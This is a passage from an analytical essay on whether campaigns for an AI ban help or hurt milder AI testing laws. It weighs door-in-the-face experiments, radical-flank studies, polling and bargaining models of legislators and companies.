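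The group that asked for the ban must also make the smaller request. Sanders and Casar could do this because their bill contains both demands. A California state senator did something similar by returning with a weaker AI safety bill after the governor vetoed a stronger one, although the vetoed bill wasn't a ban.

The retreat also has to be visible. A student who agrees to the zoo trip can assume that the assistant has given up on the two-year job, but a legislator who votes for a testing mandate can't assume that PauseAI will stop asking for a halt, and may see the mandate as a first step toward one. To offer a convincing concession, a group would have to say that testing was enough, at least for some years. ControlAI could hardly say that by its own standards. If Miller and colleagues are right, the concession matters less, and a legislator only has to notice that testing is a smaller request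 than a ban. But a testing mandate that leads to a ban isn't a small request, so the legislator still has to believe that the two are separate.

The delay between requests is another problem. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found in an early meta-analysis that the technique worked only when this delay was brief. On a campus it is a few seconds, but a legislature may take months to reject one bill and consider another. By then any guilt or sense of obligation has probably faded, and the legislator may have been replaced.

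Dillard and colleagues found that the technique works only for causes that benefit other people. This condition is easier to meet, because preventing disasters is such a cause. But the students who agreed to the zoo trip were giving up their own afternoon, whereas a legislator who agrees to a testing mandate imposes most of its costs on companies, which can object. The legislator also has to answer to party leaders as well as to the campaigner.

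A lobbyist could satisfy most of these conditions in a single meeting by asking someone to support a ban, accepting the refusal, and then asking them to support a testing mandate. A campaign run through open letters, rallies and press releases can't easily do this, because the people who refuse the ban may not be the ones who later get the smaller request.

### What if the legislator notices?

The classic experiments involved strangers who wouldn't meet again. Wong and Howard (2018), in *Think twice before using door-in-the-face tactics in repeated negotiation*, studied repeated dealings, using students in Hong Kong and experienced negotiators in Britain. In both groups, people who detected the tactic found the other side less trustworthy and were more likely to want a different partner for a later project.

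The Program on Negotiation's *The Door in the Face Technique* describes the student experiment in more detail. The 180 participants played buyers and sellers in two rounds. In the first, some of the buyers asked for the lowest possible price for a display screen, then made a moderate request as soon as the seller refused. The researchers then taught some of the sellers about negotiation tactics and asked whether they had spotted any. Sellers who had spotted door-in-the-face demanded more in the second round, when they negotiated over a microchip, and got better terms at the buyers' expense.

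Legislators could become suspicious on their own, because supporters of a pause have openly discussed online the strategy of asking for a ban to win a smaller request. Campaigners who sincerely want a ban aren't being deceptive when they accept something smaller, but legislators can't easily distinguish them from campaigners who never expected more.

### One group asks for the ban, another for the testing mandate

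In Cialdini's second experiment, when one person asked for the two-year job and another asked for the zoo trip, only 10.5% agreed to the trip. A division of labour between PauseAI and a more moderate think tank looks a lot like that setup, though it is attractive because the think tank keeps its reputation and PauseAI doesn't have to compromise.

Reciprocal concession gives a legislator who refuses PauseAI's call for a halt no reason to grant a think tank's smaller request. The think tank never asked for a halt, so it hasn't made a concession for the legislator to return, and PauseAI hasn't made one either. Guilt might carry over if people who feel bad about refusing one good cause make up for it by helping another, but not if they feel bad about how they look to the person they refused, because agreeing to a stranger's request won't repair that.

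Some evidence suggests that a refusal can even hurt the second group. In *To comply or not comply*, Snyder and Cunningham (1975) asked people by telephone to answer 50 survey questions, a number they had chosen so that everyone would refuse. When a different public service organisation asked the same people to answer 30 questions, 21.9% agreed, compared with 33.3% of people who hadn't received the longer request. Snyder and Cunningham had predicted this from the theory that people learn what they are like by observing what they do, so someone who has just refused a survey concludes that they are the sort of person who refuses surveys. Similarly, a legislator who publicly opposes a ban might come to see themselves as an opponent of AI regulation, and then oppose the think tank's testing mandate too.

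Neither experiment is big enough to establish that kind of harm. In Cialdini's, 2 of 19 people agreed when a second person made the small request, and 6 of 19 agreed when they got only the small request. If the earlier refusal made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). Snyder and Cunningham's gap of 11 percentage points could easily be luck too, since their long-request group had just 32 people. The baseline also varied a lot across Cialdini's experiments. When people were asked only about the zoo trip, 16.7% agreed in the first experiment and about twice that share agreed in the other two.

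The comparison between one requester and two is much firmer, because chance would produce a gap as large as 10 of 18 versus 2 of 19 only about 0.5% of the time. Later meta-analyses, which Terrier and colleagues summarise, also found that both requests should come from the same person. Nobody seems to have directly repeated the second experiment, though. FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists only the Cologne study, which had no condition with two requesters.

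There is fairly good reason to doubt that a think tank gains anything from the door-in-the-face effect when PauseAI's demand fails, and only a weak reason to think it loses. The think tank might still gain if PauseAI makes it look moderate to the public, since that doesn't require anyone to feel they owe it a concession.

The experiments also did not test what happens when the two requesters are known to be connected. The two requesters on campus had no obvious connection, and the two survey organisations were separate, but legislators often know which advocacy groups share funders, staff or aims. A legislator who thinks of PauseAI and the think tank as one movement might treat the request for testing as that movement's concession. The think tank would then benefit from appearing to retreat, but only with legislators who also hold it partly responsible for the ban demand, an association it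 was trying to avoid.

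## Does talk of a ban make moderate rules look more moderate to the public?

Survey experiments suggest that people can become somewhat more supportive of a mild policy when they also see an extreme one, because the mild policy looks more moderate by comparison. But most of the experiments on activist groups dealt with vandalism and violence. In the two that separated a group's demands from its behavior, the demands mattered much less.

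### Contrast and assimilation

The opposite of the contrast effect is assimilation, in which an extreme proposal or group makes related moderate ones look extreme too. A voter who hears a call to ban superintelligence might decide that everyone who worries about AI is a fanatic, including people who only want companies to test their models.

Which of the two happens seems to depend on whether people compare the moderate proposal with the extreme one or see the extreme one as typical of the whole movement. The comparison makes the moderate proposal look milder, but in the second case everyone else in the movement takes on some of the extreme proposal's reputation. A voter who thinks of the Sanders–Casar bill and the FRONTIER Act as rivals will probably find the FRONTIER Act mild, but one who thinks of both as the work of a single anti-AI movement may suspect the FRONTIER Act's sponsors of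 secretly wanting a ban.

The 1975 zoo experiments were evidence against a contrast effect, but they measured whether people would give up an afternoon. We need separate evidence on whether a law looks reasonable, because that is a different kind of judgement.

### Adding an extreme policy

The political scientist Gabor Simonovits published six survey experiments on this question in 2017. Participants compared a mainstream liberal policy with a mainstream conservative one, and some of them also saw a more extreme policy on one side. The extreme policy made the mainstream policy on the same side look more centrist, and support for that mainstream policy rose.

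Simonovits found no evidence that seeing the extreme policy changed what people themselves wanted on the issue, so plain persuasion doesn't seem to explain the gain. Seeing it apparently did change where people thought the policies stood.

An example with made-up numbers shows how proposing a ban can change a voter's choice. On a scale from 0 (leave AI companies alone) to 10 (stop them altogether), the voter stands at 5. While a testing mandate is the strictest proposal around, the voter places it at 8 and voluntary testing at 3, and prefers voluntary testing because it is closer. Then someone proposes a ban, and the voter now places the mandate at 6.5. The mandate is now 1.5 points away and voluntary testing is still 2 points away, so the voter switches to the mandate without having become more worried about AI.

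Few voters would switch in this example. The ban proposal lowers the point above which people prefer the mandate from 5.5 to 4.75, so only people between those two points change sides. Someone at 1 still wants voluntary testing, while someone at 9 already wanted the mandate. Similarly, Simonovits would expect no effect in the real experiments if everyone in the sample had extreme views.

Some participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks where liberals were overrepresented, and others came from a survey that used YouGov's software. The size of the effect differed between the two samples. Simonovits thought this might be because of the Mechanical Turk participants' politics, but it might also be because they were more attentive. If attentiveness is the reason, the effect could be weaker among voters who don't follow news about AI bills closely.

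Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* is sceptical of much of what people claim about the window, but accepts that Bernie Sanders made Joe Biden's health plan look more moderate. The plan Biden ran on in 2020 would have seemed aggressively liberal in 2012, yet it seemed fairly moderate after Sanders had spent the 2016 campaign calling for a single government insurer. Sanders did this by campaigning lawfully for a more extreme policy, as he is now doing on AI. But looking moderate didn't get Biden's plan through Congress, and the public insurance option at its centre never became law.

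Contrast can also work against a testing mandate. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* describes how someone who wants to push a position out of the debate can introduce a milder one to make the original look radical. Anthropic's draft bill may have made the FRONTIER Act look radical in this way.

### Adding an extreme group

The radical flank effect is sociologists' term for the help or harm that a movement's radical groups do to its moderate ones. The experiments most often cited as evidence that radical groups help are in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), which reports one study on animal rights and another on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total.

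Every participant read about two groups. The first had either a moderate or a radical agenda and used either moderate or radical tactics, in all four combinations. The second was moderate, and its description never changed. In the climate study, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The second group, called Global Warming Warning, educated the public, lobbied governments and demonstrated peacefully.

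In the animal rights study, the first group wanted better conditions on factory farms or an end to eating animals. The radical version of the group blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over meat trucks, and some members advocated violence against farmers.

Radical tactics by one group increased support for the moderate group in both studies. In the climate study, average support for the moderate group was 73.15 on a 100-point scale when the other group was violent and destructive, and 69.31 when the other group was peaceful. In the animal rights study, the averages were 5.25 and 5.01 on a seven-point scale. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. People also rated the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more, as expected from a contrast effect.

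A radical agenda had no clear effect on support for the moderate group. If agendas made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as big as the observed one about 72% of the time in the animal rights study (P = 0.717) and 71% in the climate study (P = 0.707). In the animal rights study, a radical agenda made people identify more with the moderate group and affected how much support they thought the group's agenda had among other people. Neither result appeared in the larger climate study.

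This looks like bad news for the idea that demanding a ban helps, since most campaigners for an AI ban have a radical demand and peaceful tactics. But the averages for the four combinations are a little more encouraging:

| The other group | Support for the moderate group, animal rights study (out of 7) | Support for the moderate group, climate study (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
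| Radical agenda, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

The overall result for agendas averages over peaceful and violent groups. The right comparison for PauseAI or ControlAI is the peaceful groups alone, and among those, support for the moderates was slightly higher with the radical agenda in both studies. Pooling the two gaps gives a gain of about 0.09 standard deviations, assuming the four combinations had equal numbers of participants. Chance would produce a pooled gap that large about 10% of the time, so this is weak evidence, and choosing the comparison after seeing the results makes it weaker. But the experiments don't rule out a small benefit from a radical demand.

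The radical agendas may also have had less effect than the radical tactics because they seemed less radical compared with the moderate version. In the climate study, people rated the radical agenda 66 out of 100 for radicalness and the moderate one 40, a gap of 26 points. They rated the radical tactics 72 and the moderate ones 26, a gap of 46 points. Simpson and colleagues suspect a different reason, that people trust what a group does more than what it writes about its aims. If so, a demand for a ban would affect the public less than a blockade of a data centre, even if people found the two equally radical.

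Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group, but not for its cause. Simpson and colleagues also asked about climate policies and people's own habits, such as eating less meat. They found no sign that radical tactics had lowered support for the wider cause, but they reported no increase either. A think tank might therefore become more popular because of radical groups without winning more support for its proposed testing mandate.

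Simpson and colleagues warned that their design may favour contrast, because participants read about the two groups one after the other and could easily compare them. With more time in between, people might remember only vaguely that a movement had some alarming members, and apply that impression to the next group they hear about. The climate study showed a hint of this. Part of the moderates' gain seemed to come from a belief that other people supported them, and once Simpson and colleagues accounted for that belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative.

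### Does the effect appear elsewhere?

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two similar experiments, run without knowledge of Simpson's results. Here too, the radical groups differed from the moderates in tactics, not demands. In the first experiment, 485 people in Britain read an invented news article about students protesting against cuts to sustainable food at a university. Support for the peaceful group was half a standard deviation higher when a second group harassed passers-by and injured a security guard than when both groups were peaceful (d = 0.50, a measure equivalent to g).

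That is a much bigger gain than Simpson and colleagues found, but simple contrast can't explain it, because people rated the peaceful group as slightly *more* extreme when there was also a violent one. Dasch and colleagues think people identify more with the peaceful group when they have a violent one to reject. So a radical group might increase support for a moderate group even while making it look more extreme.

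In the second experiment, 455 Americans read about a campaign against fracking, and the peaceful group's gain was small enough that it could be due to chance (d = 0.16). The gain was clearer among people who already sympathised with environmental causes. The result may have been weaker because the article described the two groups as former allies who had split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no shared past. If so, a think tank with old ties to pause campaigners would benefit less from them than one without such ties.

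The best evidence from a real campaign, rather than a laboratory experiment, comes from *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after the protests.

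The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more tended to warm more to Friends of the Earth. But a United Nations climate summit took place during the same fortnight, and people who followed climate news closely would have heard more about climate issues in general. Social Change Lab replied that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, and that general interest in the news should have raised both. That is a fair reply, but the evidence is still correlational. The survey also asked about both organisations in one sitting, which may have strengthened the contrast, as in Simpson's studies.

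Support for climate policies rose between the two surveys, probably because of the summit. It rose no more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil than among others, and if anything it rose less.

The survey also showed signs of polarisation. People who knew more about Just Stop Oil supported climate policies more if they identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, but less if they identified with it weakly. This pattern was clear when Social Change Lab compared people's overall levels of awareness and support, but that could be because people who dislike climate policies remember the protesters who annoyed them. Comparing changes over the fortnight is a better test of the protest's effect, and in that comparison the pattern was weaker and could easily have been chance.

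The largest experiment found that extreme protests did not help a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a test on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, more people than in all the other radical flank studies described here combined. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests also reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme protests reduced it more.

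Other studies of disruptive protest found that it mainly hurt people's opinion of the protesters. Joly, a researcher at the Free University of Berlin, found that people disliked obstructive climate protests, but that the protests didn't significantly affect support for the activists' goals. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), Nylund and colleagues got a similar result from 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme protests put people off the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that they harmed the wider movement or climate action.

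It is unclear which way extreme tactics affect support for policies. One very large experiment found that they harmed it, while several smaller ones found no harm. None of these studies found that extreme tactics raised support across the public as a whole. That counts against imitating Just Stop Oil to get an AI testing law, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of lawful demands for a ban.

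### Keeping a distance

Moderate groups may influence whether people contrast them with radical groups or lump them together. *They're going too far* reports an experiment on 1,407 Austrian adults, representative by age, gender and region, who read about a moderate climate group with or without a radical one. Reading about the radical group increased support for the moderates, but only when the moderates publicly distanced themselves from the radicals' actions rather than endorsed them. Moderates who distanced themselves seemed less radical, and people identified with them more.

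Moderates may not always need to distance themselves from radicals. The moderate groups in Simpson's experiments said nothing about the radicals and still gained support. But outside experiments, a bill's opponents will try to link its sponsors to the people who want a ban. Simpson and colleagues expect that such claims, if the public believes them, could shrink the gain in support or turn it into a loss.

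The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act could easily distance themselves from a ban. Three are Republicans, and their bill is separate from Sanders's and lets development continue. A think tank whose staff privately favour a halt would have a harder time, because it could only disown the ban by misleading people about its views. The ban campaign could also lose some support, because opponents of the ban can quote every moderate who calls it reckless.

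Distancing also conflicts with reciprocal concession. A think tank could get credit for a concession only from legislators who see it and PauseAI as one movement. But contrast works best at making the think tank look moderate when people see the two as separate, so it can't rely on both effects with the same audience.

Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a summary of research on how protest affects the public, recommends that radical and moderate groups emphasise the messages they share. Moderate groups can do this while still distancing themselves from radical ones. For example, a think tank could agree with PauseAI that companies are building systems they can't reliably control, but say that it disagrees about the remedy.

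### Which experiments are closest to a campaign for an AI ban?

In Simonovits's experiments, an extreme policy raised support for a moderate one, while in Simpson's, an extreme agenda did little or nothing to raise support for a moderate group. Both results can be right, because supporting a policy is different from supporting a group.

Simonovits asked people to compare policies, and the extreme option added was another policy on the same scale. A proposal that goes further changes how far the others seem to go. Support for a group depends on much more, including whether its members seem like decent people. A climate group that only holds up placards looks better behaved when another group throws stones, but people learn little about a group that organises training sessions from another group's demand to end fossil fuels within a year.

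The moderate climate group in Simpson's study also had little room to look milder. Its agenda was largely to educate the public and share good practice, so it scored only about 23 out of 100 for radicalness even when paired with a peaceful group. An AI testing mandate has more to gain from comparison with something stricter, because it would impose costs on some of the world's richest companies, whose lobbyists can call it extreme.

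Campaigners for an AI ban mostly write open letters, brief politicians, hold rallies and draft bills. Simonovits's experiments are the better guide to how voters compare the Sanders–Casar bill with the FRONTIER Act, and they suggest that the ban bill helps the FRONTIER Act. The closest evidence on how voters compare PauseAI with a think tank is the table's row for a radical agenda and peaceful tactics, where the benefit was tiny and may not exist. The experiments involving injured guards and vandalised property would become more relevant if campaigners began attacking AI companies.

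Talk of a ban therefore probably helps a milder bill more than it helps a milder group. This supports the argument for demanding a ban, because legislators vote on bills. But Simonovits's participants saw the competing policies together in a survey. Most voters will never see two AI bills side by side, so they would have to rely on news coverage for the comparison.

No published experiment seems to have tested this on AI by showing people a ban next to a milder rule and measuring support for the rule. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in aim (safety or innovation), who wrote them (governments or technology firms) and scope (national or international), but not in strictness.

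*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* summarises a randomised trial on AI that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The trial had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. This may worry the many campaigners who give extinction as their main reason for a ban, but the trial compared reasons for concern, not policy demands.

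The research lacks a direct test of this, which would be cheap to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups and ask each to choose between voluntary testing and a testing mandate. The first group would get only the question, and the second would read a description of the Sanders–Casar ban first. The third would also hear the mandate's sponsors reject the ban, to test whether that adds to any effect.

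### Does the public find a ban extreme?

A proposed ban can make the mandate look moderate only if people see the ban as more extreme, and the contrast wins over only those whose own views are in the middle. Americans' answers depend heavily on the question asked. In a September 2026 poll covered by Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), 68% of voters backed the bill, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

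The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) helps explain the difference, because it made 1,007 likely voters choose between two policies at a time. Its questions described a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe.

| Choice offered | Preferred the stricter option | Preferred the milder option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
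| Ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Most people would choose a ban over doing nothing, but most would also choose standards over a ban. High support for a ban may therefore partly reflect opposition to doing nothing. The institute found the same pattern with data centres, where 57% wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was allowing it with no special AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety rules.

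Standards got their highest score, 78% to 8%, in the question that didn't mention a ban, so their popularity there can't come from being compared with a ban in the same question. This weakens the support that the middle option's win might seem to give the contrast argument. The high score also leaves little room for contrast to raise support. Even if a ban demand won over everyone who chose no regulation or was unsure, support for standards could rise by at most 22 percentage points, and an effect as small as those in the radical flank experiments would add far less.

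The effect also depends on how the demand is worded. In the same survey, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That is close to what the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for, and a demand with that much support is unlikely to make other rules look moderate by comparison. A permanent ban with prison sentences might still do so, but the institute didn't ask about one.

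## Can a demand that cannot pass change a bill when nobody is misled by it?

Suppose legislators and companies ignore anchors, concessions and comparisons, and work out what each vote would lead to. A call for a ban could still change their position on a milder bill in two ways. It could make a harsher law more likely if the bill fails, or it could show them how much voters care. If the ban has no chance of ever passing, calling for it can't make a harsher law more likely, however extreme the ban is.

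### What happens if the bill fails?

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) introduced the standard model of this kind of choice, which was designed for American referendums on school budgets and other local spending. An official, the agenda setter, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law, which may be zero. Voters therefore compare the proposal with the fallback rather than with the budget they would most like.

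An official who wants to spend as much as possible will propose the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback. The worse the fallback, the more the official can get. Voters who think $8 million is about right might approve $12 million if the alternative is closing the schools. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that most voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without their approval, because the official can then no longer threaten them with closed schools.

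In Oregon, the amount a school district could fall back on if voters rejected its budget depended on a base figure from 1916, which grew by 6% a year. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, districts with a high base would spend less than districts with a low one, where rejecting the budget would leave the schools with almost nothing.

The fallback for an AI bill is what each party expects to happen if the bill fails. If everyone is sure that Congress will never pass a ban, the fallback is the same whether or not Bernie Sanders proposes one. His proposal then won't change the votes of legislators who decide on a testing mandate by comparing it with the fallback.

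### A ban that might pass

A hypothetical example shows how this changes when the ban has a chance. Laws are scored by strictness from 0 (the status quo) to 10 (a ban). The legislator with the deciding vote prefers a law at 3 and dislikes stricter and weaker laws equally if they are the same distance from 3. If the bill fails and nothing else happens, the law stays at 0, which is 3 points away. A bill at 6 is equally far away, so the legislator accepts anything up to 6. Proposing a ban that cannot pass doesn't change that limit.

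Now suppose there is a 25% chance of a later ban if the bill fails and none if it passes. Failure now leaves the legislator an average of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 7 = 4 points from their preferred outcome, so the limit rises to 7. For a company that prefers no rules, the average distance is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points, so it no longer opposes bills up to 2.5, although it used to oppose every bill.

| Chance of a ban if the bill fails | Strictest bill the legislator accepts | Strictest bill the company stops opposing |
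|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 0 |
| 2% | 6.08 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 1 |
| 25% | 7 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 8 | 5 |

So the demand needs real support, because an extreme demand with no chance of passing leaves everyone in the top row. Even a 25% chance of a ban raises the legislator's limit by only one point, to 7. Ordinary persuasion could raise it just as far, with no threat at all, if the legislator came to think that 3.5 was the ideal strictness.

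But the table may understate the effect on companies. A ban could destroy a frontier company's main business, which might be far worse for it than ten steps of regulation. If the company counted a ban as a loss of 50 points, a 5% chance of one would be enough for it to accept a bill at 2.5. An unlikely ban could therefore reduce a company's opposition while hardly affecting the legislator.

The threat also changes what supporters of a ban will accept. Someone whose ideal is 10 would rather take a 25% chance of a ban than accept a bill below 2.5, and the company would rather take that chance than accept a bill above 2.5. In this simple version, only a bill at exactly 2.5 suits both. If both sides dislike gambling, more bills suit both. For example, if each side's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and its ideal, large losses count for much more, and both prefer any bill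 between about 1.3 and 5 to taking the risk.

### Who writes the bill?

A legislator's willingness to accept a stricter bill matters only if someone proposes one. A sponsor who wanted a law at 8 could now get 7 instead of 6. But a sponsor who wanted a law at 4 could already pass it and would have no reason to propose a stricter one. Romer and Rosenthal reach the same result for an official who wants a particular budget rather than the largest one possible.

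A committee chair who sides with the companies could instead use the threat of a ban to pass a weaker bill. If a ban has a 25% chance of following the bill's failure, the legislator would accept even a bill at 0.5, which is 2.5 points from their ideal, because the expected distance if the bill fails is 4 points. The chair could therefore propose an almost empty law and win, provided that such a law was enough to end the campaign for a ban.

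All this assumes that the deciding legislator must accept or reject the bill as written. If other legislators can amend it freely, they may move it to 3, the deciding legislator's ideal, with or without a threat. Romer and Rosenthal warned that legislatures leave more room than referendums do for new alternatives, coalitions and vote-trading. Their 1978 model has a single vote and no uncertainty, so the chance of a later ban is added here. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) took a step in that direction by considering uncertain turnout and a sequence of elections.

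### Making the threat believable

The threat to the company is the chance of the harsher law multiplied by how much that law would hurt it. On the original scale, a 50% chance of a licensing law at 6 is an expected harm of 3 points, which is more than the expected harm from a 25% chance of a ban. Campaigners who make their demand more extreme therefore weaken the threat if doing so loses them too much support.

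The licensing threat would not affect the legislator in the example, who dislikes a law at 6 exactly as much as having no law. Which threat works better depends on whether the bill lacks votes or the companies are blocking it.

People who think a ban is hopeless often argue that any country that stopped would lose to one that carried on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument with a model of two states that each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. In the model, racing is faster but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states race if they think losing control would do little harm compared with the benefits of winning, and both do better by pausing if they think the harm would be great enough. At levels of harm in between, there are cases where each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and cases where the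 leader pauses but the state behind it races.

Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium now, but that the room is growing as people come to see the danger as greater. Some of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Their model treats each state as a single player, so it leaves out the legislators who would have to vote for the ban and the companies that would fight it. The model gives a reason not to put the chance of a ban at zero, but a legislator can't use it to judge whether the chance is 2% or 25%.

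### Showing how many voters care

The second route can work even if a ban never passes. Legislators don't know how many of their voters care enough about AI to change their vote over it, and polls are a poor guide because answering one takes little effort. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable, but many of the 64% may rarely think about the subject. Spending a Saturday at a rally takes more effort, so turnout is better evidence of how many voters care strongly.

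Suppose a legislator thinks local concern is equally likely to be strong or weak. A big crowd would turn up 60% of the time if concern were strong and 20% if it were weak. Seeing a big crowd should raise the legislator's estimate that concern is strong from 50% to 75%. An online petition is much easier to fill. If a petition would attract plenty of signatures 90% of the time when concern is strong and 80% when concern is weak, its success should raise the estimate only to about 53%.

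This argument supports campaigning that takes effort, whether or not the campaigners ask for a ban. A large rally for a testing mandate would also be informative, perhaps more so than a rally for a ban, because it would attract people who want testing but dislike a ban. But people who publicly support an unpopular demand probably care a great deal. The legislator also has to guess which policies would win the crowd's votes. If only a ban would satisfy them, supporting a testing mandate might win none.

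Voters' concern can also affect companies. In Baron's model (*Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics*, 2014), an activist makes an issue matter more to the constituents of pivotal legislators. Lobbying those legislators then becomes more expensive, so the company lobbies less and regulates itself more.

### Do companies give way to avoid a stricter law?

Industry representatives have sometimes said openly that firms act early to avoid regulation. Herbert Phillips, the technical director of an American trade association for home appliance makers, thought that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) quotes Phillips and then works out when moving first would benefit a firm.

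In their model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. Lobbying takes money and effort, so companies can prevent it by offering less than the law would deliver. If a law would be worth 10 to consumers but winning it would take money and effort worth 4, a voluntary cut worth a little over 6 is enough to keep them from lobbying.

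More pressure doesn't always produce a larger concession. If organising is so expensive that consumers would never start, the companies make no voluntary cuts. If it is very cheap, cuts large enough to keep consumers from organising may cost the companies more than fighting the law would, so they may again make none. Between these extremes, companies make voluntary cuts, which get larger as organising gets cheaper.

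Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on 17 toxic chemicals that American companies had to report releasing but that no regulation limited. Total releases of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The researchers measured the threat of regulation by the share of each state's population that belonged to two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. States with a larger share of members released less per dollar of goods shipped, after adjusting for income, population and several other differences. The researchers also allowed for the possibility that pollution affects who joins such groups or where members live.

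The pattern fits the theory, but fear of regulation may not fully explain it. The new reporting rules also made companies look bad to investors, and the companies whose share prices fell most when the data came out went on to cut their emissions more than their peers did. The measure of threat counts members of two large, fairly mainstream organisations, so the pattern is evidence that companies respond to organised support, but it doesn't show that they respond to extreme demands.

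A demand can also be too big for the threat behind it. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) models how activists confront companies directly. In the simplest version, the activist makes a demand, promises a reward for meeting it and threatens harm for refusing. The company gives in if complying costs no more than the reward and the avoided harm combined. If a campaign would cost a company $50 million, an endorsement is worth $10 million to it, and each extra safety measure costs $20 million, the company will agree to at most three measures and will adopt none if the activist insists on ten.

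Baron's later model goes further, because there the activist moderates its demand in order to get a bigger concession in advance.

### A radical threat and a moderate partner

A moderate group might benefit from threats that someone else makes. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, tested this in an online experiment with 837 usable responses. Participants played the roles of two internet companies, a moderate privacy group and a radical one. Each company offered privacy protections to the moderate group, which could work with only one of them. The chosen company got an endorsement worth $20. The radical group ran a hacking campaign against the other company, which cost that company $30, $45 or $52.

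Being chosen was therefore worth the $20 reward plus the avoided harm, so in theory companies should have offered $50, $65 or $72. Their average offers were $8 to $14 lower, but rose as the radical group's threat grew. Part of the rise occurred because the researchers excluded participants who had lowered an offer when the threat increased. About two-thirds of the people playing the moderate group gave money to the radical group's campaign, even though the instructions never mentioned that this would bring them better offers.

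This division of labour doesn't depend on anyone feeling obliged to return a concession, so it avoids the problem in the zoo experiments, where a second requester got almost nothing. But the game's rules guaranteed that a deal with the moderate group would protect the company, whereas a think tank that negotiates a testing mandate can't stop PauseAI from campaigning for a halt the next day.

### Will the pressure stop?

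The worked example assumed that passing the mild bill removes the chance of a ban. If a 10% chance remains, the company leaves bills unopposed only up to about 1.7, down from 2.5. If the full 25% remains, the company gains nothing by letting a bill pass, so it opposes every bill again and the legislator's limit falls back to 6. If the company thinks the bill would make a ban more likely, it will oppose even a bill that costs it nothing.

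Baron and Diermeier found the same difficulty in activist campaigns. A company will change its practices before a campaign only if the activist can commit to leaving it alone afterwards, or if the change sends the activist to another target. Otherwise they expect a hold-up problem, in which the activist responds to each concession by demanding more. A reputation for keeping promises can help the activist commit, since an activist who deals with many companies has a reason to protect that reputation.

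Campaigners who sincerely want a ban can't easily make that promise, though their sincerity helps make the threat believable. They may not need to promise anything if the mandate satisfies enough of the voters who support them, because the chance of a ban would then fall whatever the campaigners wanted. Companies would have a reason to concede, and the campaigners would lose much of their support.

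### Real concessions and cosmetic ones

Some AI safety researchers oppose mass campaigns for a pause because they expect companies to respond with whatever looks good to the public. Useful safety research is often technical and hard to explain, so a company under pressure might move money from it to public relations and to staff who ensure minimal compliance. Governments could make a similar mistake, as they arguably did when they banned plastic straws. These researchers accept that a radical group can create pressure that a moderate group can use, but they think this works best when the right policy is simple, and they doubt that the right AI safety policy is.

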